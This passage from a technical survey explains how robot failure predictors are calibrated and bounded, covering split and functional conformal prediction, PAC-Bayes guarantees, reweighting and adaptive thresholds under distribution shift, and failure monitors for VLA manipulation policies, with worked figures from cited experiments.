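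Neither method reverses the order of two cases, so neither makes a predictor better at telling them apart.

Mao and colleagues tried seven calibration methods on their predictors and kept the one with the lowest ECE. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and a variant that averages several nearly monotonic fits worked best for the cart pole and the Donkey Car. Calibration reduced the ECE in all but one of 72 comparisons. For the single-image network on the racing car at 180 steps, the ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.009. On the physical Donkey Car at 90 steps, the same kind of network still had an ECE of 0.075 after calibration, and the monolithic LSTM had 0.21, so its predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

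Some of the published values contradict each other. The Brier score can never be smaller than the square of the ECE, because the average squared error in a bin is at least the square of the bin's average error. For the single-image network on the cart pole at 10 steps, the ECE before calibration is 0.135, which requires a Brier score of at least 0.018, but the listed score is 0.002. The improvement is too consistent for such errors to explain, but the individual figures may be unreliable.

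### Setting an alarm threshold by ranking

Split conformal prediction turns any risk score into an alarm with a known limit on missed hazards. "Split" means that the engineer keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Suppose higher scores mean more danger, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold τ. The engineer collects n hazards, scores them, and sets τ to the k-th lowest score.

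The alarm misses a new hazard only if its score is below τ. In that case, fewer than k of the calibration hazards have a lower score, so the new hazard is among the k lowest of all n + 1. If the hazards are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Therefore

P(missed) ≤ k / (n + 1).

To keep this at or below a target δ, the engineer uses the largest whole number k that does not exceed δ(n + 1).

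In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues had 598 calibration hazards and a target miss rate of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, the threshold is the 11th lowest score, and the guaranteed miss rate is 11/599, or 1.84%. They used only one hazard from each run because hazards from the same run resemble each other and so are not independent.

With 49 hazards, 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest score. With 48 hazards, k would be 0, and only an alarm that is always on could meet the target. The number of hazards, n, must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 99 for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target.

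The ranking argument works for any score, even a useless one, but a bad score causes many false alarms, as in the rice-pouring experiment. False alarms also increase as the target gets stricter. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the target from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16% to 28% with the separate safety encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the planner's encoder. At 0.2%, 598 hazards are barely enough to set the threshold, which depends only on the least suspicious one.

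### One calibration set can be unlucky

The probability in the ranking argument is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new hazards, but a robot runs with the threshold from just one calibration set. In their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain that if the scores have a continuous distribution, the threshold's true miss rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. This distribution gets narrower as the number of calibration hazards grows.

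With 598 hazards and a 2% target, the true miss rate is between about 1.0% and 2.8% in 90% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 2% in about 35%. With 49 hazards, the 90% range is 0.1% to 5.9%. Averaged over calibration sets, the miss rate is within the target in both cases, but an engineer with 49 hazards knows much less about the miss rate of the alarm on a particular robot.

A lower threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. With 598 calibration hazards, using the 7th lowest score instead of the 11th gives at least 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no more than 2%. The miss rate can exceed 2% only if at most 6 of the 598 fall among the lowest-scoring 2% of all hazards, which has a binomial probability of 4.5%.

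Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler formula, which subtracts √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) from the target, where n is the number of hazards and β is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. For β = 5% and 598 hazards, it subtracts five percentage points from a target of 2%, which leaves no usable threshold. The formula would need more than 3,700 hazards to give one. For rare events, the exact calculation is worth the extra effort.

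### Calibrating on hazards or on safe cases

A threshold calibrated on hazards limits the rate of missed hazards, and the same ranking argument applied to safe cases gives a threshold that limits the rate of false alarms. Neither threshold limits the other kind of error, because the scores of one group don't show how the other group's scores are distributed. If hazards and safe cases had the same distribution of scores, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss 95% of hazards.

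Monitors for robot arms are often calibrated on successful runs, because failures are scarce and there are many ways to fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) builds both the score and the threshold without any failed runs. Its method detected previously unseen kinds of failure on the tasks it tested, but the statistical guarantee covers only how often a successful run sets off the alarm.

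An engineer with enough hazards and safe cases can compute both thresholds. An alarm threshold meets both targets if it is no lower than the one from the safe cases and no higher than the one from the hazards. If the safe cases give the higher threshold, the score does not separate hazards from safe cases well enough to meet both targets, and the engineer has to relax a target or improve the predictor.

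Even an alarm that meets both targets can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose it misses 2% of hazards and goes off in 16% of safe cases, and one case in a hundred is a hazard. Out of 10,000 cases, it catches 98 of the 100 hazards but also raises 1,584 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms are real. Conformal prediction controls error rates among hazards or among safe cases, but how often an alarm is right also depends on how common hazards are.

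### Thresholds for whole runs

A monitor that makes a decision at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, and these add up over a run just as small risks of failure do. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a failure detector for robots on simulated household tasks in which a successful run takes 8,557 steps on average. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a run of that length would have a 99.98% chance of at least one.

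Foresight makes fewer decisions than this, about 427 per run, because it checks for failure only when the policy plans its next group of actions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, it would still raise a false alarm in 35% of successful runs.

Tightening the limit for each step is impractical. To keep the total chance at 5% over 8,557 independent steps, the chance per step would have to be about 0.0006%, and setting that threshold with the ranking argument would require some 167,000 independent cases. Successive scores are also not independent. If the camera is dirty, for example, the score may stay high for the entire run.

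The solution is to treat each run as one case. The engineer runs the monitor on successful runs that it was not trained on, records the highest score in each, and ranks these maxima. With 99 runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest maximum, and at most 5% of new successful runs will exceed it at any point. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the ranking only compares whole runs.

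A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms at the most difficult moment of the task. A monitor's score might be around 0.1 while the arm approaches a cup and around 0.4 while it grasps, when the hand hides the cup from the camera. A threshold high enough for the grasp would raise no alarm at a score of 0.3 during the approach, although 0.3 is unusually high for that stage.

Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold vary over time. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for curves in general. For a monitor, it starts with the average score μₜ of successful runs at each step t and a typical deviation σₜ from that average. Each calibration run i, with scores sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, gets one number, its largest deviation relative to what is typical:

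Rᵢ = maxₜ (sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − μₜ) / σₜ.

The engineer ranks these numbers and takes the value r at the position that the false-alarm target requires, which is again the 95th of 99 for a 5% target. The threshold at step t is

τₜ = μₜ + r·σₜ.

A new run's score exceeds this threshold at some point exactly when the run's R is greater than r, so the ranking argument applies to the whole run. Suppose σₜ is 0.02 during the approach and 0.1 during the grasp, and r is 3. The threshold is then 0.16 during the approach and 0.7 during the grasp, so a score of 0.3 during the approach sets off the alarm.

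Diquigiovanni and colleagues compared their conformal bands with a naive band that took the middle 90% of values separately at each moment. With 18 sample curves, the naive band contained an entire new curve 41% of the time for smooth waves and 5% for curves with many independent bumps. The conformal bands contained 90% to 91% of new curves in both cases. Part of the naive band's shortfall comes from estimating the quantiles from so few curves.

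The guarantee requires that μₜ and σₜ come from different runs than the ones being ranked. Diquigiovanni and colleagues point out that if the width function is computed from the calibration runs, the new run is no longer exchangeable with them. The calibration runs tend to be closer to their own average than a new run is, because they helped determine it. With a single calibration run, for example, the average would be that run, and its deviation would be zero.

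Zhang and colleagues use the calibration runs, but not the test runs, to compute μₜ and σₜ and to train the predictive part of their world model. For one set of tabletop tasks, they use a false-alarm target of 2%, which requires at least 49 successful calibration runs, but their data split leaves only about 25. They also choose each target by the accuracy it gives, and the target for the household tasks is 20%. Their thresholds may still work well as alarm settings, but the numbers do not support the claim that the false-alarm rate stays below the stated target. An engineer could fix most of this by estimating μₜ and σₜ from the training runs and collecting more successful runs.

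Time-varying thresholds also rely on runs following a similar schedule. A slow run may still be in the approach when most runs are already grasping, and the looser threshold for the grasp would miss a real problem. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes how SAFE, a failure detector that uses the hidden states of a VLA policy, sets its threshold by the same functional method.

### Error bounds for the probabilities

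Conformal prediction can also put an interval around a predicted probability of safety. Mao and colleagues sort their validation cases by predicted probability and divide them into equal-sized bins. From each bin they draw N cases at random, with replacement, and measure the difference between the average prediction and the fraction of cases that were safe. They repeat this M times and rank the differences. For a target of 95% and M = 99, the bound c for that bin is the 95th smallest difference. A new prediction q that falls into the bin gets the interval from q − c to q + c.

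On test data, these bounds contained the calibration error an average of 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the Donkey Car, against a target of 95%. Coverage varied by four to six percentage points around these averages, so some bins probably fell short of the target. The bounds averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the Donkey Car, so a prediction of 85% for the racing car becomes an interval from about 76% to 94%.

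The width of the interval depends partly on N. Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated and 80% of the cases in a bin are safe. In random draws of 100 cases, the safe fraction varies by about eight points in either direction, so c would be about 0.08 even with no calibration error. A larger N would narrow the interval without improving the predictor. Drawing more samples also adds no new cases to the bin. The theorem covers another random draw from the same validation data, so it applies to new data only to the extent that the bin represents them.

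More importantly, the bound applies to the average error of a bin. Suppose half the cases in the 80% bin have a true 99% chance of staying safe and the other half have a 61% chance. The bin's average is right, but the prediction is 19 points off in every case. Mao and colleagues aimed to bound the error for a given history of images, but their theorem does not do this. An interval of 76% to 94% describes how well such predictions match outcomes on average, so a car approaching a particular bend may still have only a 50% chance of staying safe.

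Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. They interpret a guarantee for robot runs as holding on average over runs, not for any single one. One partial remedy they describe is to divide each error by an estimate of the case's difficulty, much as functional conformal prediction divides by σₜ, so that difficult cases get wider intervals. The guarantee still holds only on average, but the intervals are more useful.

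An average error rate can also hide failures on a whole type of hazard, like the block in the maze experiment. An engineer who knows about the type can calibrate on it separately, and the ranking argument then applies within that type. A 2% target requires at least 49 hazards of the type, and this method doesn't help with types that nobody thought to separate.

### Bounds that hold for one training set

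Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, take a different approach based on PAC-Bayes theory ("probably approximately correct"). They train a predictor and bound its error on the same data. Instead of a single network, they train a probability distribution over network weights and draw a network from it for each new environment. They fix a prior distribution in advance, using separate data. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of the N training environments,

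expected error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N/β)) / 2N ).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. For N = 10,000 and β = 5%, the added term is 2.0 percentage points if the distribution has not moved, and 5.4 points if KL is 50. A network that memorises its training data has a low training error but a large KL, so memorising does not produce a low bound.

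Each environment counts as one case. A missed failure is a failed run with no alarm before the failure, and a false alarm is a successful run with at least one alarm. As with functional conformal prediction, dependence between the steps of a run does not affect the guarantee.

Farid and colleagues use a small example to show why bounding the total error isn't enough. A sensor reading o and a hidden disturbance e are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if o + e is at least 1, which happens in 12.5% of cases. For a positive reading, the chance of failure is o/2, which never exceeds 50%, so "safe" is always the more likely label. The predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure, even with unlimited training data. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate bounds for missed failures and false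 alarms.

They tested the method on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images and needs half a second, or 10 images, to stop. In one setting, the drone crashed in 25% of simulated environments without the predictor. The bound on the predictor's total error was 12.8%, and its actual error in new simulated environments was 10.1%. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the actual error 12.5%. In 30 real flights, the predictor caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. With only 11 failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. For a robot arm grasping mugs, the error on the real robot was slightly above the bound in one of three settings, with 4 errors in 30 trials (13.3%) against a bound of 13.0%. This could be chance, given so few trials, or the result of a difference between simulation and reality.

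Farid and colleagues argue that their PAC-Bayes guarantee is stronger than conformal prediction's because it holds with high probability for the one data set the engineer has. In their tests, conformal predictors met the target on average, but many individual ones did not. This criticism is right for the basic method, as the 35% of unlucky calibration sets shows. They also write that a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees takes too much computation except in very simple settings. But Lindemann and colleagues show that split conformal prediction can give such a guarantee with a slightly stricter threshold, which takes no more computation than sorting the scores. This is the simpler option for an engineer who already has a trained predictor. PAC-Bayes uses the same environments to compute the bound and improve the predictor, but it needs thousands of them.

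Both kinds of guarantee require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, so they cover only the kinds of variation the engineer sampled. Farid and colleagues sampled thousands of obstacle fields, so their bound holds for new obstacle fields generated in the same way. If all the calibration runs of a race car come from one track, the guarantee applies only to new runs on that track. To cover new tracks with a 2% limit on missed hazards, the engineer would need one hazard from each of at least 49 tracks, chosen at random from the kind of tracks the car will meet. Even then, rain or a worn camera could break the guarantee. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as errors occur, does not need this assumption, but it controls only the average error rate over a long period.

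## Keeping predictions reliable when conditions change

A robot may soon leave the conditions its calibration covers, because the lighting changes, tyres wear down and engineers retrain the controller. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear and sensor drift can make error rates estimated from calibrated thresholds inaccurate. It recommends adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments.

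### What can change

Darkness, blur or a dirty lens changes the camera model o, so the same state produces a different image. Worn tyres, a faulty steering motor or a processing delay changes the physics f, so the same action leads to a different next state, though each image may still look normal.

A predictor that forecasts first and then evaluates the forecast can cause a shift even if nothing in the world has changed, because its evaluator learned from camera images but classifies distorted forecasts. A new controller also causes a shift, even though o and f stay the same, because it takes the robot into states that were rare in the calibration data.

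A neural controller can stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data, but the pole stayed well within its safe range. On average, the controller handled every change in the pole's mass, but it failed more often under stronger gravity. An alarm for unfamiliar input would have gone off in many harmless runs, so Lin and colleagues argue for predicting safety itself under the new conditions.

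### Adapting the evaluator to distorted forecasts

The image evaluator of Mao and colleagues missed 53% of hazards in badly distorted forecasts of the racing car. In their 2025 paper, they reduced this with MEMO, a method that adjusts the evaluator to each new image without any labels. It makes B altered copies of the image y, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's outputs:

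p̄(safe) = (1/B) · Σ V(safe | aᵢ(y)).

Here aᵢ is one of the alterations and V is the evaluator's output. MEMO then changes the evaluator's weights by one step of gradient descent to reduce the entropy of this average,

H = −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄),

and the adapted evaluator classifies the image. If three copies get safety scores of 90%, 80% and 40%, the average is 70%. Entropy is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, so the step pushes the average above 70%. The cheapest way to do this is usually to make the copies agree, which trains the evaluator to ignore the distortion.

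The table shows the results on the 500 distorted forecasts for each robot.

| Robot | F1 score, standard evaluator | F1 score, with MEMO | Hazards missed, standard evaluator | Hazards missed, with MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 63.9% | 81.7% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart pole | 67.2% | 76.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 93.0% | 94.1% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The improvement on the racing car is large and comes mostly from detecting more hazards. If half of the 500 images were unsafe, the two F1 scores would imply false alarms in 28% of safe cases without MEMO and 26% with it. On ordinary images, the racing car's F1 score fell from 99.6% to 97.1%. On a mixture of ordinary and distorted forecasts for the cart pole, MEMO missed about as many hazards as the standard evaluator.

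The test mainly measures how well the evaluator handles distorted pictures, because people labeled the forecasts by looking at them. A clear picture of a future that never happens would still mislead the evaluator. The 7% is therefore not the miss rate of a complete predictor, which was about 17% at best on the racing car at 60 steps.

MEMO also pushes the evaluator towards confident answers, whether or not the confidence is justified. If half the copies look safe and half look unsafe because the car is on the boundary, the output should stay near 50%, but MEMO moves it towards one side. If the average starts on the wrong side of 50%, MEMO makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong label. This may be acceptable for a program that outputs only labels, but anyone who needs probabilities has to recalibrate them after the adaptation.

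The altered copies must also have the same correct label as the original. This is plausible for a change in contrast. However, the seven alterations that Mao and colleagues use include sliding images, and sliding a Donkey Car's forward view sideways can make the car appear closer to the lane boundary.

### Lowering confidence when the input looks unusual

MEMO addresses distorted images but not unfamiliar situations. For unfamiliar situations, the 2025 paper relies on its conformal intervals, arguing that an unusual trajectory makes the prediction less certain and therefore widens the interval. But the width depends only on which bin the prediction falls into, so a confident but wrong prediction on a dark track gets the same narrow interval as a confident and correct one on a bright track.

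Later measurements on a physical Donkey Car suggest that this happens often. In 2026, Mao and colleagues tested whether a safety predictor's own confidence could distinguish altered conditions from normal ones. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. They therefore use warning signals from a separate world model to lower the predictor's confidence.

The perception score ρ measures how badly the world model's autoencoder reconstructs the last 100 images. It is 0 if the average pixel error is at or below its mean in normal driving, and rises to 1 at two standard deviations above that mean. Larger errors also score 1, so dim images and black ones can get the same score.

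The dynamics score δ combines twelve measurements. Three describe how much the world model's forecasts vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Six describe the steering, such as how often it changes direction and how long it stays constant. The other three mainly describe how closely changes in steering match changes in the latent state. The method computes how far the twelve measurements are from their usual values, accounting for their correlations, and rescales this distance to between 0 and 1, as it does for ρ.

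Both scores raise the temperature that divides the log-odds of the predicted safety chance:

T = Tₖ · exp(w_ρ·ρ + w_δ·δ).

The researchers fitted Tₖ, the ordinary temperature for horizon k, on normal driving, and the weights w_ρ and w_δ on a mixture of normal and artificially altered data. If Tₖ = 1, w_ρ = 1.1, ρ = 1 and δ = 0, then T is about 3. A prediction of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, and dividing by 3 gives 0.98, or a probability of about 73%. A prediction of 5% likewise becomes 27%, so the method also weakens warnings of near-certain failure.

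Before this step, the method averages the safety predictor's outputs over the original image and eight copies with slightly different contrast, colour saturation and noise. The weights of the safety predictor and the world model never change.

### Tests in darkness and with faulty steering

The car drove on an indoor track about 20 metres long. An overhead camera measured its distance from the intended path, and frames in which this distance was too large counted as unsafe. The researchers recorded 25 normal runs and 37 more under four altered conditions: darkened images, blurred images, random noise added to the steering and throttle commands ("actuation bias"), and delayed processing with short freezes of the camera image ("latency").

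The data used to fit the weights included none of these alterations, but it did include others, such as fog, frost, pixelation and mismatched speeds. The strongest existing method in the comparison was density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature when an image's features are far from those of known images. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over horizons from 5 to 50 steps.

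| Method | Darkness | Blur | Actuation bias | Latency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging over copies only | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaging and ρ | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
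| Averaging, ρ and δ | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The full method had an average error of 0.116, 37% lower than the 0.184 of density-aware calibration. Averaging over copies alone gave a lower error than density-aware calibration, and adding ρ provided the rest of the improvement. Adding δ made no significant difference (p = 0.66).

That is surprising for the steering and latency faults, which do not change the content of individual images. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the closed loop, in which a steering fault takes the car off its usual path and the camera then records views that were rare in the autoencoder's training data. The perception score alone distinguished runs with steering faults from normal runs with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the dynamics score. Using both raised it to 0.84.

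This explanation depends on the fault changing the view before it causes harm. Worn brakes on a straight road may have no visible effect until the driver or controller first brakes. The paper lists open-loop control and faults that never affect the camera image as exceptions. The test also averages over whole runs, and in the runs with steering or latency faults, more than half the frames were unsafe. In many of them, the car had already drifted away by the time its view was unusual. The result is good evidence that images eventually reveal such faults, but not that they do so in time for the car to stop.

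δ may also perform poorly because it uses disagreement between forecasts, which is not a reliable sign that the physics have changed. In a simulation in *When World Models Lie*, a car entered a slippery zone at 1.5 times its training speed. The disagreement among several learned forecasts stayed low, but the difference between the forecast and the next observation rose. An engineer could leave δ out for this Donkey Car. The repeated forecasts it needs take 279 of the 525 milliseconds per prediction when the program starts each one from scratch.

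### Calibration does not restore lost information

In normal conditions, the Donkey Car's safety predictor had an AUROC of 0.986 at 5 steps and 0.897 at 50. In darkness, this fell to 0.834 at 5 steps and 0.547 at 50, which is close to chance. With the other three alterations, the AUROC at 50 steps was between 0.68 and 0.71.

Raising the temperature cannot fix this, because a hazard whose predicted chance of being safe is above 50% stays above 50%. A robot that requires a 90% chance of safety would stop more often in the dark, which is sensible, but it would stop in both safe and dangerous places.

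A program that always outputs 50% would have a calibration error similar to the full method's. Its error would be the distance between 50% and the share of cases that turn out safe. Based on the share of safe frames in each condition, that distance is about 0.13 in darkness, 0.21 with blur, 0.02 with actuation bias and 0.07 with latency. The average is 0.11, slightly better than the full method's 0.116. The method's predictions are still more useful than a constant 50% at short horizons, where the underlying predictor can distinguish many safe cases from unsafe ones.

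The full method's calibration error was also 0.121 in normal conditions, so an engineer should not assume its probabilities are accurate to within a few percentage points, even on the original track.

### Reweighting the calibration data

When only the controller has changed, old calibration data can remain useful. The new controller may brake harder or take bends faster, but a given action in a given state has the same effect as before. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by counting each calibration case according to how much more common it has become,

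w(x) = (probability of x under the new controller) / (probability of x under the old one),

where x contains the state and the action. Suppose 10% of a robot arm's movements used to be fast and now 50% are. Each fast movement in the calibration data gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each slow one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold then comes from the weighted ranking of the scores.

The engineer can estimate the weights without knowing these probabilities by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. The weight for each case is the classifier's odds that the case is new, corrected for the number of old and new cases. Training the classifier requires examples of the new states and actions but no labels for their outcomes.

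Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested the method on a world model's one-step forecasts for a Franka robot arm. They took 192 recorded steps from 15 runs and simulated a change of controller by sampling steps with large movements more often. The error bounds were supposed to hold in 90% of cases. Under the strongest shift, they held in 55.0% without weights, 91.0% with exact weights, and 90.9% with learned weights.

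Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases determine most of the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this. In the example with fast and slow movements, 100 weighted calibration cases are only about as informative as 36 unweighted ones. In the experiment, 500 weighted cases were equivalent to 73. Capping every weight at 5 increased the effective sample size but reduced coverage to 83.8%, because the weights no longer matched the new conditions.

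The experiment tests the statistics cleanly, but it was easy for the classifier because the entire shift depended on one known quantity, the size of the movement. Real controller changes can involve many quantities at once. Reweighting cannot correct for actions that the old controller never took. The method also fails if the physics change, because the same state and action then lead to different outcomes.

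### Leaving room for a shift of limited size

An engineer can use robust conformal prediction without knowing how conditions have changed, as long as they can put an upper limit on the size of the change. One way to measure that size is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distribution of hazard scores shifts by at most 1% in total variation, an alarm calibrated to miss 1% of hazards misses at most 2%. If the shift could be as large as 5%, the only threshold that guarantees a miss rate of at most 2% is one that keeps the alarm on all the time.

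*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies this idea to monitors. The monitor subtracts a correction from the predicted safety margin. With high probability, the true margin is at least as large as this corrected value, provided the shift stays within the assumed limit.

Better calibration data can reduce the robust correction. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the robot can measure some feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial calibration scores for those conditions, and the correction only has to cover the difference between the artificial scores and real ones.

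The method was tested in a simulated corridor where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles, with a target of 90% safe runs. The vehicle estimated the conditions from the obstacles' average sideways speed. When the vehicle did not replan along the way, plans based on the original calibration data led to frequent collisions. Plans based on artificial data without the robust correction still led to some collisions. With the correction, the vehicle avoided nearly all collisions, and the error bounds met the 90% target in all ten test environments. The generative model had been trained on five of these environments, and the other five mostly lay between them, so the test provides little evidence about conditions outside that range. The method also needs an estimate of the size of the remaining shift, which usually requires some data from the new conditions.

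People also make predictions less reliable because they react to the robot. If a car drives faster after an update, pedestrians may wait instead of crossing, and recordings of how they behaved around the slower car no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) handles this by changing the car's plan in small steps. The car starts with a large safety distance, such as two metres around each pedestrian's predicted path. After each round of driving, the method recalibrates the distance and adds an allowance for how much the next change of plan could alter the pedestrians' behaviour.

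The allowance is proportional to the size of the change, so it is small for small updates. To calculate it, the engineer needs an upper limit on how strongly pedestrians respond to the car, which is hard to establish for real people. A safety predictor can cause the same problem, because a robot that brakes at every alarm no longer behaves like the robot in the calibration data.

### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

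If nobody can describe or limit the shift in advance, the robot can adjust its error bounds from its own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for this. Suppose a predictor forecasts a car's distance from the edge of the track and adds a margin of error, which should be too small in only a fraction α of steps. The rule sets the margin at step t so that a fraction αₜ of earlier errors exceeded it. When the outcome is known, it updates

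αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a margin that was too small lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next margin. A margin that was large enough raises αₜ by 0.0005. The changes balance if one margin in ten is too small.

This gives a guarantee without exchangeability. After T steps with E errors, adding up all the updates gives

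αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − E).

The value αₜ cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the margin is infinite, so no error can occur and αₜ rises. Above 1, every case counts as an error and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and rearranging the equation gives

|E/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds for any sequence of images, faults or weather. With α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. The error rate is therefore certain to be within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 steps, or about 15 minutes at 20 frames per second.

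Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed error bounds failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, but the adaptive bounds stayed close to their 90% target. But they measured this over windows of 500 trading days, so one bad week would hardly have affected the result.

One second of wrong forecasts can be enough for a robot to crash. Suppose αₜ is 10% when the race car reaches an oily patch, and from then on every forecast is wrong by more than the margin. The margin may take 23 consecutive errors, or 1.15 seconds, to become infinite. A car at 3 m/s travels about 3.5 metres in that time, although it needs only 2.1 metres to stop. After a long stretch of easy driving, αₜ may have risen to 50%, and there could then be 112 consecutive errors, lasting 5.6 seconds. The long-run average would still be on target because the easy stretch contained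 so few errors.

A larger γ shortens this delay but makes the margin fluctuate more. Later methods try to avoid a fixed trade-off between the two. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift, and bounds its performance over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested a method that stayed close to its 90% target after an abrupt change in artificial data, while earlier methods did less well. However, this result was averaged over 250 steps, which would be 12.5 seconds for the race car.

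Wider margins also lead to more false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore combine adaptive conformal inference with predictors that keep learning, so the forecasts improve and the margins can shrink again. In tests with two kinds of race car, this kept the share of detected collisions high with a smaller increase in false alarms. Their monitor requires error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and the obstacles, which a robot with only a camera does not have. *When World Models Lie* applies the same update rule to latent states in a safety filter.

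Adaptive methods need the outcome of each forecast to correct later ones. A forecast for 60 steps ahead can only be checked three seconds later, and by then the car may have left the track. If the alarm makes the car brake, the method gets no usable feedback on that forecast, because nobody can tell whether the car would have left the track without braking. Comparing each one-step forecast with the next image avoids both problems, but a model can be accurate one step ahead and still be wrong about the bend three seconds away.

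## Predicting failure in long manipulation tasks

A race car has to stay on the track at every moment, but a robot arm that packs groceries or cooks a meal has to complete several steps in order, so the same camera image can mean different things at different stages. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before the arm reaches for the object, a sign of a missed grasp after the command to lift it, and the goal once the arm has put it down. A predictor therefore needs information about what the robot has done so far as well as the current camera image.

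### What counts as failure, and when it starts

Most monitors for VLA policies predict task failure, which is not always a safety violation. Their predictions cover a harm only if the definition of success rules it out. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a real arm on six tasks in *Progress Probes P²*. One task was to move an open bag of coffee without spilling any beans, so predicting failure included predicting spills. Another was to stack two wooden blocks, and a low predicted chance of failure there is no evidence that the arm will avoid someone's hand.

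It is often unclear when a failure starts. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, went through recorded runs frame by frame and marked the first moment when the robot clearly deviated from its task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. Some of the robots recovered and finished the task, so a missed grasp can be the start of a failure in one run and a short delay in another, and only later frames show which it was. Marking these moments is slow, so most recordings are labeled only with the final outcome.

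### The policy's internal activations

As a VLA policy computes its next action, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. SAFE, a 2025 monitor described in *SAFECAST*, estimates risk from these activations. The engineer runs the policy on its tasks many times and stores the activations hₜ just before the final layer at every step. The engineer then trains a small network f to turn them into a risk score, rₜ = f(hₜ), with a target of 1 at every step of a failed run and 0 at every step of a successful one. A functional conformal band, computed from other successful runs, provides the alarm threshold. Since the policy already computes the activations, scoring them takes less than 0.2 ms.

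Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object to these labels in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly but then fails to place it in the bowl, SAFE's training also labels the good grasp as a failure. That label is correct if the monitor is meant to predict whether the run will eventually fail. For example, if 40% of runs fail and the first image contains no clue about the outcome, the right score at the first step is 40%, and a network can learn this from outcome labels. But if the monitor is meant to detect that something has already gone wrong, every label before the failed placement is wrong. Detecting a failure therefore requires some way to find when it started.

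The choice of labels also affects when alarms go off. *ReAP* compared SAFE's labels with labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed run. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. An alarm unrelated to the outcome scores 0.5. With SAFE's labels, SAFE's simplest network scored 0.80, but its first alarm came on average 93% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. With the rising labels, the first alarm came earlier, at 64% on average, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.69.

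### Novelty and disagreement

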